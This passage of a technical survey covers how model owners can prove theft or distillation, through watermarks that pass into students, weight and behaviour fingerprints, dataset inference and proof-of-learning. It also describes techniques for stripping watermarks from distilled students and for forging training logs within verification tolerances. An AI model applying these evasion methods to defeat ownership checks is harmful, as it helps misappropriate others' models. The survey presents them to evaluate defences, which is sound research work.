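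A provider that has logged its answers to suspicious accounts can test for those answers, even if the thief used only some of them. In the table, with a marked share of 5% and access to token probabilities, the p-value stayed below $10^{-30}$ when only a tenth of the logged answers had gone into training. OpenAI and Anthropic have published evidence about accounts to support their accusations, but no test of this kind. Even a tiny p-value would show only that marked text had reached the student, which can also happen innocently through text collected from the web.

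Watermarks can pass into a student model through reasoning traces as well as chat answers. *TextSeal* (2026) trained students on watermarked reasoning traces, after removing problems that the student could already solve. All three watermarks it tested passed into the students, with a p-value as low as $4 \times 10^{-110}$.

### Which marks students learn

In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether students can learn a mark well enough for it to show in a single answer. They trained a Llama 2 model on 640,000 marked passages, about 160 million tokens. When one preceding token determined the green list, a typical 200-token answer from the student had a p-value of about one in a million. When two preceding tokens determined the list, the p-value was 0.1, which is too high to show that the answer was marked. Students also needed more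 training text to learn weaker marks.

Using more preceding tokens creates more contexts, and the student sees each one less often. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, measured the effect with students trained on 200,000 marked question-and-answer pairs. They tested KGW and SynthID-Text, a method that Google has built into its Gemini chatbots. The p-values are for a million tokens of the student's text:

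| Preceding tokens used | KGW | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below $10^{-25{,}000}$ | below $10^{-4{,}000}$ |
| 1 | below $10^{-2{,}500}$ | below $10^{-800}$ |
| 2 | $2 \times 10^{-23}$ | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

A watermark that identifies a chatbot's text may not reveal whether another model was trained on that text. For the mark to pass into that model, the owner has to use simple rules, which are also the easiest for a thief to work out.

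### Students that shed the mark

Pan and colleagues tried three ways of removing the mark, none of which needed the secret key. In the first, another model paraphrased the training text. The second also made the paraphrasing model avoid tokens that seemed to be green. The third lowered the probability of those tokens whenever the trained student generated text, and left the training text unchanged.

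To estimate which tokens were green, they compared the student's predictions before and after training. Learning about a subject changes the predictions differently in different contexts, but the mark favours the same tokens whenever the preceding token is the same. Averaging the changes over many contexts therefore removes most of the effect of subject knowledge and leaves the effect of the mark.

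The table shows results for KGW with one preceding token. The quality score comes from MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10.

| Student | p-value, 30,000 tokens | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | – | 2.64 |
| Trained on marked text | $8 \times 10^{-79}$ | 3.99 |
| Ordinary paraphrasing | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3.40 |
| Targeted paraphrasing | 0.74 | 2.94 |
| Neutralised while writing | 0.012 | 4.02 |

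Ordinary paraphrasing left strong evidence of the mark. Targeted paraphrasing removed that evidence, but also removed most of what the student had gained from the teacher. Neutralisation looks like the best choice for a thief, since it did not reduce quality.

Pan and colleagues' results suggest that a weak trace of the mark survives neutralisation, although they conclude that neutralisation eliminates it thoroughly. The p-value fell from 0.10 for 10,000 tokens to 0.03 for 20,000 and 0.01 for 30,000. If the trend continued, it would be about 0.00002 for 100,000 tokens. Neutralisation also leaves the mark in the student's weights, so a judge who obtained the weights could run the student without neutralisation.

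Paraphrasing can even backfire if the mark lies in the meaning of the text. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* put such marks into 10% of a teacher's reasoning traces. Paraphrasing the traces made the mark easier to detect in the student, probably because the paraphrases repeated the same association in new words. The test assumed that the thief used only one teacher and did not know what the mark was.

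Further training on ordinary text also weakens a learned mark. Gu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on unmarked web text removed it from individual answers. In the experiment by Sander and colleagues, a second round of training on human-written conversations raised the p-value only from about $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$. Their test pools thousands of predictions, so it can detect traces too faint to show in one answer.

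### Several teachers, or human text

A company that distils several models mixes their marks. Pan and colleagues trained a student on equal amounts of text from two teachers, one using KGW and the other SynthID-Text. With 10,000 tokens of the student's text, the p-value for KGW rose from $4 \times 10^{-28}$ to $6 \times 10^{-9}$, and for SynthID-Text from $7 \times 10^{-11}$ to 0.003. The KGW result is still strong evidence, and testing more text might well recover the SynthID-Text mark. In an extreme case, two KGW teachers had exactly opposite green lists, and their marks cancelled out. With more teachers, each using a random key, detection became steadily harder while the student's quality stayed about the same. This could matter in practice, since the American agencies accuse DeepSeek of distilling twelve models.

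Human text dilutes the mark less than unmarked machine text does. When marked answers made up 10% of the training text, Sander and colleagues obtained a p-value of about $10^{-15}$ if the rest was unmarked machine text and about $10^{-32}$ if people had written it. They suspect that human text shares fewer word sequences with the marked answers and so overwrites less of what the student learned from them.

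### What a strong mark costs

A mark strong enough to pass to a student model can also make the teacher's answers worse. The clearest evidence comes from a related use of watermarks, in which owners mark their own open model by training it to imitate a marked teacher. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (Hwang, Nasery and colleagues, 2026) re-examined one such method, which marks only French answers and had been reported to cause little loss of quality.

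On French benchmark questions, accuracy fell only from 64% to 61%. But when the model wrote stories, its perplexity rose from 4.6 to 28.3, and the score that another language model gave its writing fell from 7.8 to 3.7 out of 10. With $\delta$ halved from 4 to 2, the perplexity was still more than twice that of the unmarked model, and with $\delta$ at 1 the mark was too weak to detect reliably. Sander and colleagues found little effect on their students' benchmark scores, but these results suggest that writing quality can decline even when such scores barely change.

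Hwang and colleagues reduce the damage by favouring only green tokens that the model already considers almost as likely as its first choice. If "warm" and "mild" are nearly tied, preferring "mild" does little harm. In one setting, this raised perplexity by only 2%. The mark is too sparse to find in a short text, but an owner can pool a thousand answers to detect it. However, the students learned from the teacher's complete token probabilities. A thief usually gets only text, from which a sparse mark may be harder to learn.

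In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu and Robey (2026) address theft more directly with a watermark they call a fingerprint. They use a small proxy student, as in antidistillation sampling, to choose the tokens that should make the mark easiest to detect after training. They report that the mark is easier to detect than earlier marks and reduces quality less in mathematics, conversation and programming, even when the owner does not know the student's architecture.

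None of these text marks can pass into a student that never sees the teacher's text, such as one whose answers the teacher only grades. Anthropic says Zhipu used Claude this way. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) puts a mark in the grades instead, by rewarding certain forms of answer and ways of solving a problem. The student picked up these habits from the grades alone. The habits remained detectable after further training, though deliberate attempts to remove them weakened them more than further training did.

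## Can a copy be recognised if the original was never marked?

The owner of an unwatermarked model can look for a fingerprint, a trait that the model already has and its copies inherit. Fingerprinting does not reduce the model's accuracy, and an owner can start after the model is public. In 2024 a team of Stanford students released a model called Llama3-V, and outsiders suspected that it came from the Chinese model MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. They tested it on a rare skill, reading ancient Chinese oracle bone inscriptions. The students acknowledged the reuse and withdrew the model, as Xu and colleagues recount.

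Few models have such a distinctive skill, so researchers have looked for fingerprints in a model's decision boundary, its weights and internal activity, and its answers to specially designed questions.

### Inputs near the decision boundary

*IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) fingerprints a classifier with inputs close to its decision boundary. For example, a classifier might output "yes" when a single measurement is above 0.50. Fine-tuning might move a copy's boundary to 0.51, while an independent classifier might have its boundary at 0.62. All three output "yes" for 0.90, so that input can't distinguish the copy from the independent classifier. Neither can 0.505, because the original outputs "yes" and the other two output "no". At 0.55, the original and the copy output "yes" and the independent classifier outputs "no", so the best inputs are near the boundary but not on it.

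The owner of an image classifier starts from a picture and repeatedly adjusts its pixels until it lies at a suitable distance from the boundary between two labels. The Carlini-Wagner method, an established way of making adversarial examples, finds pictures near the boundary but takes about 20 minutes for each on an ImageNet classifier, because it searches for the smallest change that fools the model. The fast gradient sign method is much faster but produces pictures too far from the boundary. IPGuard allows changes of any size and takes 76 seconds. The owner records the labels their model gives to many such pictures and checks whether a suspect model gives the same ones. In tests, this identified copies that had been fine-tuned, retrained or compressed, and cleared dozens of independent classifiers.

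Inputs that fool one model often fool independent models trained for the same task. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum addressed this in 2021 with "conferrable" adversarial examples, which fool the victim model and its copies but not independent models. The owner trains some copies and some independent models, then searches for inputs with a high value of

$$\text{share of copies fooled} \times (1 - \text{share of independent models fooled})$$

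An input that fools 90% of the copies and 20% of the independent models scores 0.72, while one that fools 95% and 80% scores 0.19. The owner can include copies trained only on the victim model's answers, so this method can also target extraction. But it requires training many models, which is impractical when each one is a large language model.

### Weights and internal activity

If the owner has the suspect model's files, the obvious step is to compare the weights directly. But a thief can rewrite the weights without changing any of the model's answers. Take attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each token draws on the others. For two tokens with internal vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, it computes a score from two weight matrices:

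$$s_{ij} = x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top$$

If the thief doubles every number in $W_Q$ and halves every number in $W_K$, both matrices change but every score stays the same. *Large Language Model Copyright Auditing via Fingerprinting* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes HuRef, which avoids this problem by comparing products of matrices, such as $W_Q W_K^\top$. Including the token embeddings in the product also cancels any reordering of the model's internal channels.

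REEF, another method they describe, compares what the models compute. It feeds the same texts to both models and builds a table for each, showing how similar the model's internal vectors are for every pair of texts. After centring the tables $K$ and $L$ around zero, it measures their agreement with centred kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert L\rVert}$$

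Here $\langle K, L\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and the denominator scales the score so that identical tables score 1. Rotating, reordering or rescaling a model's internal vectors does not change the score. REEF can also compare models of different widths, because their tables are the same size. Its weakness is that independent models may organise texts similarly. For example, two models that learned from similar data will probably both place a recipe closer to another recipe than to a contract.

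Weights are less affected by shared data. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, trained four small language models, one for each combination of two random starting points and two datasets. Models with the same starting point had embeddings that clearly matched, even when they were trained on different data. Models with different starting points had no significant match, though training on the same data gave their attention layers some similar patterns.

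### P-values without training new models

A similarity of 0.9 between two models is weak evidence of copying unless we know how often unrelated models score that high. Training hundreds of large language models to find out is impractical, but the owner can use the random choices made in training the original as a basis for comparison.

Zhu and colleagues use the order of the hidden units, or neurons, in each layer. The initial weights of all the units come from the same random distribution, and standard training methods treat the units alike. If the units had started in a different order, training would have produced the same network with its units in that order. Every ordering of the finished units was therefore equally likely, so the owner can shuffle them and use the shuffled model for comparison. With $T$ shuffles, the p-value is

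$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles at least as similar to the suspect model}}{T+1}$$

If none of 99 shuffles resembles the suspect model as closely as the real ordering does, $p$ is 0.01.

Smaller p-values would need far more shuffles, so a faster version of the test pairs each unit in one model with its closest match in the other, then checks whether the matched units appear in the same order in both models. If the models are independent, every pairing is equally likely. Four units would all be in the same order by chance once in 24 times, and ten units once in 3.6 million. The smallest Llama 2 model has 11,008 units in each of its 32 layers. For its fine-tuned derivatives, such as Code Llama, the p-values were too small for the software to represent. Four independent models gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.88.

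Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data from different random starts. The p-values stayed between 0.12 and 0.82, so shared data did not cause a false alarm. The guarantee depends only on how the owner trained the victim model, so the owner does not have to trust the suspect developer's claims. But a thief can defeat this version by shuffling the units. A more robust version aligns the units first and also works across architectures, but its p-values are not exact.

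Zhang and Goldstein align the embeddings instead. They calculate the rotation that best turns one model's embeddings into the other's, and assume that for unrelated models this rotation would be random. For related models it should be close to no rotation at all, or to a simple reordering of the $n$ channels. If $c$ measures how well the channels line up, with $n$ as the maximum, the p-value is roughly at most

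$$n!\; e^{-c^2/2}$$

The factor $n!$ allows for every possible reordering. In one experiment, researchers took Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 896 channels, replaced its vocabulary, reset its embeddings to zero and trained it on 12 billion tokens. The new embeddings came to resemble the old ones because the model's other weights had carried over. The test gave $c = 325.9$ and a p-value of about $10^{-20{,}806}$. This is overwhelming evidence of a shared origin, but not necessarily of copying, since the test also counts two models as related if their developers happened to start from the same random numbers.

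The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues checks whether a suspect model gives higher probabilities to examples that come later in the owner's shuffled training data. It doesn't need access to the suspect model's weights.

The correlation $r$ is usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. With $n$ examples, the result is roughly $r\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations from chance. If $r$ is 0.01, 10,000 examples give a result 1 standard deviation from chance, which is unremarkable, while a million give 10 standard deviations, for a p-value of about $10^{-23}$. Some texts are easier to predict than others, which adds noise. Subtracting an independent model's log-probabilities removes much of this noise and cuts the number of queries about tenfold.

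The same test found a likely error in the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model popular with researchers. Its developers describe it as trained on data without duplicates, but its predictions follow the training order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of $10^{-60}$.

### The Pangu dispute

In July 2025 a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, while Qwen2.5-14B uses all of them. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, alleged that Huawei had converted Qwen2.5-14B into a mixture-of-experts model, a process called upcycling, and then continued training it. Alibaba's licence allows others to build on Qwen2.5-14B, so the accusation was mainly that Huawei had failed to credit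 Alibaba and had falsely claimed to have developed Pangu independently.

The evidence was a simple statistic. Each layer has four attention matrices, called query, key, value and output. For each type of matrix, Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation $\sigma_l$ of the weights in every layer $l$, which measures how widely they spread around their average. They then correlated the two models' lists:

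$$\rho = \text{corr}\big((\sigma_1^A, \dots, \sigma_L^A),\ (\sigma_1^B, \dots, \sigma_L^B)\big)$$

For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the 12 models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also checked a mixture-of-experts model that the Qwen team had openly upcycled from a smaller one, and found that it had kept much of the smaller model's pattern. They argued that even the 13 trillion tokens of training that Huawei reported had not erased the traces of Pangu's origin.

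Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which develops Pangu, denied the accusation on 5 July. It said it had not built the model by further training another company's model, and that the architecture contained important innovations of its own. It also said it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used, but did not specify which models that code came from.

Defenders of Pangu objected that the same calculation gave high correlations for models with no known connection. The objection is serious because the statistic reduces billions of weights to one number per layer for each type of matrix. Suppose the spreads in one model's four layers are 0.020, 0.022, 0.025 and 0.029, and in another's 0.031, 0.034, 0.036 and 0.041. The correlation is 0.99 simply because both lists rise with depth. If different developers' training methods tend to produce similar trends, independent models will score highly.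 Some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9, so 0.927 was less exceptional than the typical range suggests.

Later evidence supports the statistic more than this criticism suggests. Shao and colleagues tested it on many more models and found that it separated related from unrelated ones almost perfectly. They also mention two studies suggesting that an unnamed "famous open-source MoE model" came from Qwen2.5. One is the Pangu paper, and the other is an early version of Zhang and Goldstein's work, whose test aligns individual channels and is much harder to pass by coincidence. But in the February 2026 version, Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu as a model "of unclear origin". The correlation was a good reason to investigate Pangu, but not proof of copying, because Yoon and colleagues had too few comparison models to estimate how often independent models would score 0.927. Huawei has published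 Pangu's weights, so outsiders can apply stronger tests.

### Answers to chosen questions

If the suspect model is available only through a service, the owner must rely on its answers, and ordinary answers can be misleading. Zhu and colleagues compared models' next-token predictions and found that Llama 2's differed more from those of Code Llama, which was derived from it, than from those of Amber, which was trained independently.

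One approach is to examine a model's answers to chosen prompts. LLMmap, for example, sends a suspect model manually written prompts about its knowledge and safety training. A neural network then turns the replies into a list of numbers, which LLMmap compares with the lists for known models. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) introduced ZeroPrint, which rewords prompts without changing their meaning and measures how the answers change.

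TRAP instead searches for a string of text that makes the victim model choose a particular number when the string is added to a request for a random one. An independent model is unlikely to choose the same number. However, TRAP's developers designed it to recognise one exact model. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out that fine-tuned or compressed derivatives often do not respond to the string.

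Their own method, published in August 2026, uses multiple-choice questions, so that differences in wording do not matter. The owner picks an answer that the victim model considers unlikely, then searches for added text that makes the model choose it. Let $L$ be the log-odds of that answer, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $q$ is its probability. The strength of the fingerprint is the smaller of two numbers:

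$$\Gamma = \min\{L_{\text{with added text}},\ -L_{\text{without it}}\}$$

If the text raises the probability of answer C from 3% to 95%, the two numbers are 2.94 and 3.48, so $\Gamma$ is 2.94. The owner keeps only questions with a large enough $\Gamma$ and counts how often the suspect model gives the planned answers. Very strong added text starts to change the answers of independent models too, so a larger $\Gamma$ is not always better.

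Researchers usually score these methods by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a derived model gets a higher similarity score than an independent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across four model families, the counterfactual method averaged 0.986, compared with 0.913 for ZeroPrint and 0.793 for TRAP. It scored 1 on three families, so its AUC on the fourth was about 0.94. The tests assumed that the suspect model's provider did not know the secret questions.

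### How the methods compare

Papers often test fingerprints on different models, so Shao and colleagues built a common benchmark, LeaFBench. It contains 149 versions of seven base models, with changes including fine-tuning, compression, merging and new system prompts. The last column below shows how many derived models each method identifies when its threshold allows it to flag 1% of independent models. Zhang and Goldstein ran their own method on the benchmark.

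| Method | What it compares | AUC | Derived models caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Goldstein's test | Alignment of embeddings | 1.000 | 100% |
| Pangu statistic | Spread of attention weights | 0.995 | 99.2% |
| HuRef | Products of weight matrices | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| REEF | Internal activity | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| TRAP | Answers to optimised prompts | 0.712 | 22.7% |
| LLMmap | Answers to handwritten prompts | 0.632 | 25.3% |

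Methods that use a model's weights are far more reliable than those that use only its answers. Accuracy makes this gap look much smaller because only about one pair in seven is related. LLMmap classified 84% of the pairs correctly, but calling every pair unrelated would score about 86%.

The methods that use answers do better when the owner's model is a chatbot, because chatbots answer more consistently than models trained only to continue text. TRAP's AUC was 0.839 for the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.545 for the base version. TRAP was also slow. Even after Shao and colleagues shortened its search, it took about three hours for a test that HuRef finished in 50 seconds.

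The counterfactual method's result is much better than any answer-based result in this table, but it comes from a different set of models. TRAP also scored higher on those models than on LeaFBench, so some of the difference may be due to easier comparisons. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Queries, Representation & Detection*, identified about 100 untried combinations of fingerprinting techniques and concluded that the field needs harder benchmarks and sounder comparisons with simple baselines.

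### Why distilled students are harder to recognise

A fine-tuned copy starts from the victim model's weights, so it inherits the order of the hidden units, the alignment of the embeddings and traces of the training order. A student that starts from its own random weights and trains only on the victim model's answers does not inherit the first two. It might pick up a faint trace of the training order through the answers, but Kuditipudi and colleagues tested only models derived from the owner's weights.

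LeaFBench includes seven models labelled "distillation", and HuRef recognises them perfectly. Here, recognition means identifying the base model the student started from, not the teacher it learned from. One of the seven is a Qwen2.5-14B model that DeepSeek trained on answers from its R1 model. HuRef correctly traces it to Qwen, which supplied the weights, but cannot reveal that R1 was the teacher. On the same seven models, the methods that use only answers had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.57, so they could barely recognise even the base model.

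A student model resembles its teacher mainly in behaviour, but similar behaviour can have other causes. Zhang and Goldstein cite research showing that language models of different origin often give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions. For classifiers, conferrable examples work around this problem. They are inputs on which models trained to imitate the victim give the same answers as it does, while independent models do not. Finding such inputs for a large language model would require distilling many students and finding comparable models that certainly never learned from the teacher's answers. Such models are hard to find now that chatbot text is all over the web.

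## Can the training data or the training record prove ownership?

A thief who copies a model usually doesn't get its training data or the record of its training. An owner who has kept both can use the data to test a suspect model and the record to show who trained the original.

### What a model remembers of its training data

Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) observe in *Dataset Inference* that every copy of a model contains something the original learned from its training data. Training pushes a classifier's decision boundary away from the training examples, so those examples tend to lie slightly further from it than new ones do. A copy inherits some of this pattern, even if the thief never saw the data.

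Maini and colleagues explain the effect with a simple linear model. Each input has some features that determine its label $y$, which is +1 or −1, and $D$ further features $n$ that are pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The model's weights start at zero, and training adds each of the $m$ examples to them, multiplied by its label. The margin $y f(x)$ measures how far an input lies on the correct side of the boundary:

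$$y f(x) = c + y\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\, n_i \cdot n$$

The useful features contribute $c$, which is the same for every input. If the input is new, its noise is unrelated to the noise in the training examples, and the sum averages zero. If it is one of the training examples, the sum also contains that example's noise multiplied by itself, which is always positive and averages $D\sigma^2$. Therefore

$$\text{average margin on training examples} - \text{average margin on new examples} = D\sigma^2$$

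Suppose there are 50,000 training examples and 900 noise features with a variance of 1. The gap between the average margins of training examples and new ones is then 900, but margins vary by about 6,700 from one example to the next, so a single example is almost no evidence of whether the model was trained on it. If the owner averages over all 50,000 training examples and as many new ones, the difference between the two averages varies by only about 42 by chance, so a gap of 900 is clear. Dataset inference pools weak signals in this way. Membership inference, which tries to decide whether one particular example was in the training data, does little better than random guessing here.

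### Measuring the distance to the boundary

A neural network's boundary is too complicated for a formula, so the owner has to measure the distances. With white-box access, the owner uses the suspect model's gradients to search for the smallest change that makes the model assign an image to each of the other classes. With black-box access, the owner moves the image step by step in a random direction until the model's label changes, and records the distance. This method, called Blind Walk, needs only labels. Maini and colleagues repeat it 30 times per image, and testing 100 images takes up to 30,000 queries.

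The owner first measures these distances on the victim model, for private training images and for public images it never saw. A small network, the scorer, learns to tell the two groups apart. The owner then measures the suspect model and runs a statistical test on whether the scorer still separates the groups. The result is either "stolen" or "inconclusive", never "innocent". The table shows approximate p-values with only ten private images:

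| Suspect model | CIFAR-10, black-box | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-100, black-box | CIFAR-100, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | $10^{-42}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-44}$ | $10^{-16}$ |
| Fine-tuned copy | $10^{-27}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
| New architecture, trained on the stolen data | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-14}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Trained on the victim's probabilities | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-3}$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
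| Trained on the victim's labels | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-3}$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Independent model | 0.68 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |

Black-box measurement, which uses random directions, usually worked better than the gradient search, perhaps because it captures the typical distance to the boundary rather than the shortest. Copies made by extraction were harder to recognise than fine-tuned ones because they learned about the private data only through the victim model's answers. Still, in most cases fewer than 50 private images were enough for significance at the 1% level.

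### False alarms and evasion

Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, found a flaw in the control. The independent model in the CIFAR experiments had trained on the same public images that the scorer used as examples of "not private". They therefore split the CIFAR-10 training set in half, gave one half to the owner and trained an independent model on the other. With ten private images, the test wrongly flagged this model as stolen, with a p-value of about $10^{-8}$. On CIFAR-100 the p-value was about 0.01. Using more private images made the false positive stronger. Using a larger scorer or training it on more varied data did not solve the problem.

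The accused model had seen neither the owner's images nor the public ones, so something other than training must have separated the two groups. Szyller and colleagues prove that models trained on data from the same source have similar margins on average. This makes it hard to tell whether a suspect model learned from the owner's images or from others like them. Two companies could easily train on data from the same source, for example if they bought it from the same vendor.

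Szyller and colleagues also question the linear argument. The gap grows with the number of noise features, but noise makes the classifier less accurate. In the weak-signal case they analyse, accuracy is at most 62% with 1,000 noise features but can reach 99.9% with ten. With ten noise features and 50,000 training examples, an owner who tests 10,000 of them still accuses an independent model 31% of the time, if the threshold balances false alarms against misses. Every query also shows the suspect's operator a private example, so testing that many would expose a fifth of the private data, which a hospital could hardly allow with patients' records.

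A thief can also hide the pattern through adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered to fool it. An image's distance to the boundary then depends less on whether the image was in the training data. Szyller and colleagues tested this on the copy that should be easiest to catch, which had the victim's architecture and all of its training data. The p-value rose to 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100, and longer walks did not help the owner. Accuracy fell from 92% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 60% on CIFAR-100. These are large losses, though newer forms of adversarial training reduce accuracy less. A thief who has only the weights may lack the data for adversarial training, but could distil the stolen model into a new one.

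### Encoders and language models

Some models, such as encoders, have no decision boundary to measure. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers for other models to use, and developers often train it without labels (self-supervised learning). In 2022 Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues adapted dataset inference to such models. The owner fits a statistical description to the suspect encoder's outputs for some of the private training images. If the outputs for the remaining private images fit this description better than the outputs for new images do, the suspect encoder probably derives from the owner's.

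Maini, Jia and colleagues extended the method to language models in 2024. For each text, they calculate many weak signs of memorisation from the suspect model's token probabilities, such as how predictable the text is overall and how improbable its least likely tokens are. They use part of the data to decide how much weight to give each sign, and the rest to test whether the weighted signs differ between the disputed texts and held-out texts, which the model can't have seen.

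*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) explains that this test's p-value is meaningful only if the held-out texts are unseen and come from the same distribution as the disputed ones. Suppose a newspaper tests whether a model was trained on last year's articles, using this year's as the held-out texts. The model may predict last year's articles better because it learned about that year's names and events from other sources. The test would then falsely indicate that the model had trained on the newspaper.

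Few authors set comparable texts aside. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025), Zhao, Maini and colleagues propose generating them. A small language model learns the author's style from some of the texts and writes new endings for others. The owner then compares how well the suspect model predicts the real and synthetic endings. But machine-written endings may be easier or harder to predict than human ones for reasons unrelated to training.

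*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by using random strings that already occur in ordinary data, such as cryptographic hashes and shortened web addresses. Anyone can generate more strings of the same kind, so the comparison is fair, as it would be if a publisher had added a random number to an article. For strings the model had not seen, most of the signs did no better than guessing, as they should. The method works only if the disputed data contains enough such strings.

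These tests need token probabilities, which many services withhold. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) checks whether a suspect model more closely resembles reference models trained on the disputed data or reference models trained without it. The judge must be able to train these reference models, which is realistic for a dataset used in fine-tuning but not for most of a large model's training data.

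All the language-model versions of dataset inference test whether a model was trained on certain texts. A company that distils a chatbot trains on the chatbot's answers instead, and may have separately collected the same web pages the chatbot was trained on. Dataset inference therefore suits a publisher whose texts were taken better than a provider whose model was distilled.

### Keeping a record of the training

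Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turn to the training record. Someone who steals finished weights has no record of how they came about, and making one honestly would mean training a model. During training the owner logs:

- the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints
- which examples went into each step, and a hash of each batch
- the hyperparameters

The owner encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. In a dispute, the verifier first checks that the initial weights look like random draws from the stated distribution. Without this check, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random initialization. An owner who started from an existing model needs a valid log for that model too.

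The verifier then loads a checkpoint $W_t$, repeats the next $k$ steps with the logged data, and compares the result $W'_{t+k}$ with the logged checkpoint $W_{t+k}$. The log passes if

$$d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

where $d$ is a distance between sets of weights and $\delta$ is the tolerance. To save work, the verifier checks only the largest updates in each pass through the data, on the theory that forged logs contain unusually large jumps.

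The tolerance can't be zero, because repeating the same training step can give slightly different weights. Computers round, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it rounds back to 100 after each addition. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors split a sum among thousands of units that may finish in a different order each time.

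These differences accumulate as training continues. Jia and colleagues measured them for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 for 78,000 steps, as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating a single step gave a difference of 0.001. Repeating the whole run, with the same initial weights and the same data in the same order, gave 0.96, so the two runs ended almost as far apart as independently trained models. Software settings that remove some of the randomness reduced this to 0.57, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, and they did not help with a larger network. The verifier therefore has to check short stretches of training and allow for some error in each.

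### How the tolerance lets forgeries through

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, showed how a thief can fake a training history that stays within that tolerance. For example, the distance from the initial to the stolen weights might be 1 and the tolerance 0.01.

1. The thief draws random initial weights and rearranges them so that the largest sits where the stolen model has its largest weight, the second largest where it has its second largest, and so on. The weights still pass the test for randomness but are now as close to the stolen model as possible.
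2. The thief draws a straight line from these weights to the stolen ones and logs 200 evenly spaced points on it as checkpoints. Neighbouring checkpoints are 0.005 apart.
3. The thief alters the logged training images, invisibly to the eye, until training on them hardly changes the model.
4. The verifier loads a checkpoint and trains on these images. The weights stay where they are, 0.005 from the next logged checkpoint, and the log passes.

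The checkpoints in the forged record were not produced by training from one to the next. On CIFAR-10, the most efficient version of the attack passed verification with between 1,000 and 6,000 forged steps and took less time than honest training. It also worked when the thief used different images from the owner's, so comparing the two datasets would not have exposed the forgery.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, objected that Zhang and colleagues had let the attacker choose the settings. In the CIFAR-100 test, checkpoints were 100 steps apart and the tolerance was 10%. When Fang and colleagues reduced these to 10 steps and 1%, as a verifier could, the attack no longer worked. But they found more general attacks, which they say need a fraction of the computation of the earlier ones. One exploits the rule that the verifier checks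 only the largest updates. The thief includes some large, genuine updates so that the forged ones go unchecked.

A better rule sets the tolerance for each step in proportion to the smaller of the logged and repeated updates. In the example above, the repeated update is almost zero, so the rule allows almost no error, and the discrepancy of 0.005 fails. This rule stopped every attack known at the time. Fang and colleagues could not prove that it would stop future ones, because a proof would require knowing exactly how noise affects training and whether someone who has the final weights can find a way to reach them that takes less computation than honest training. Both are open problems. *PoLO* (2025) tries to make forgery harder by dividing training into segments and putting a watermark in each that depends on the previous segment. A forger then has to replace the whole chain of watermarks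 without ruining the model.

Another approach is to remove the noise. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) has the trainer compute with extra precision, round the results and record the direction of rounding wherever another processor might round differently. An auditor with a different graphics processor can then reproduce the weights exactly, so the check needs no tolerance. But the auditor has to repeat the training, and everyone else has to trust the auditor.

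### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof, like the one in ZkAudit, can show that the committed data produced the weights. It removes the need for an auditor, and a verifier can check it quickly. The proof also needs no tolerance for numerical differences between computers, because the system first converts the model's numbers to whole numbers, which every computer adds in the same way.

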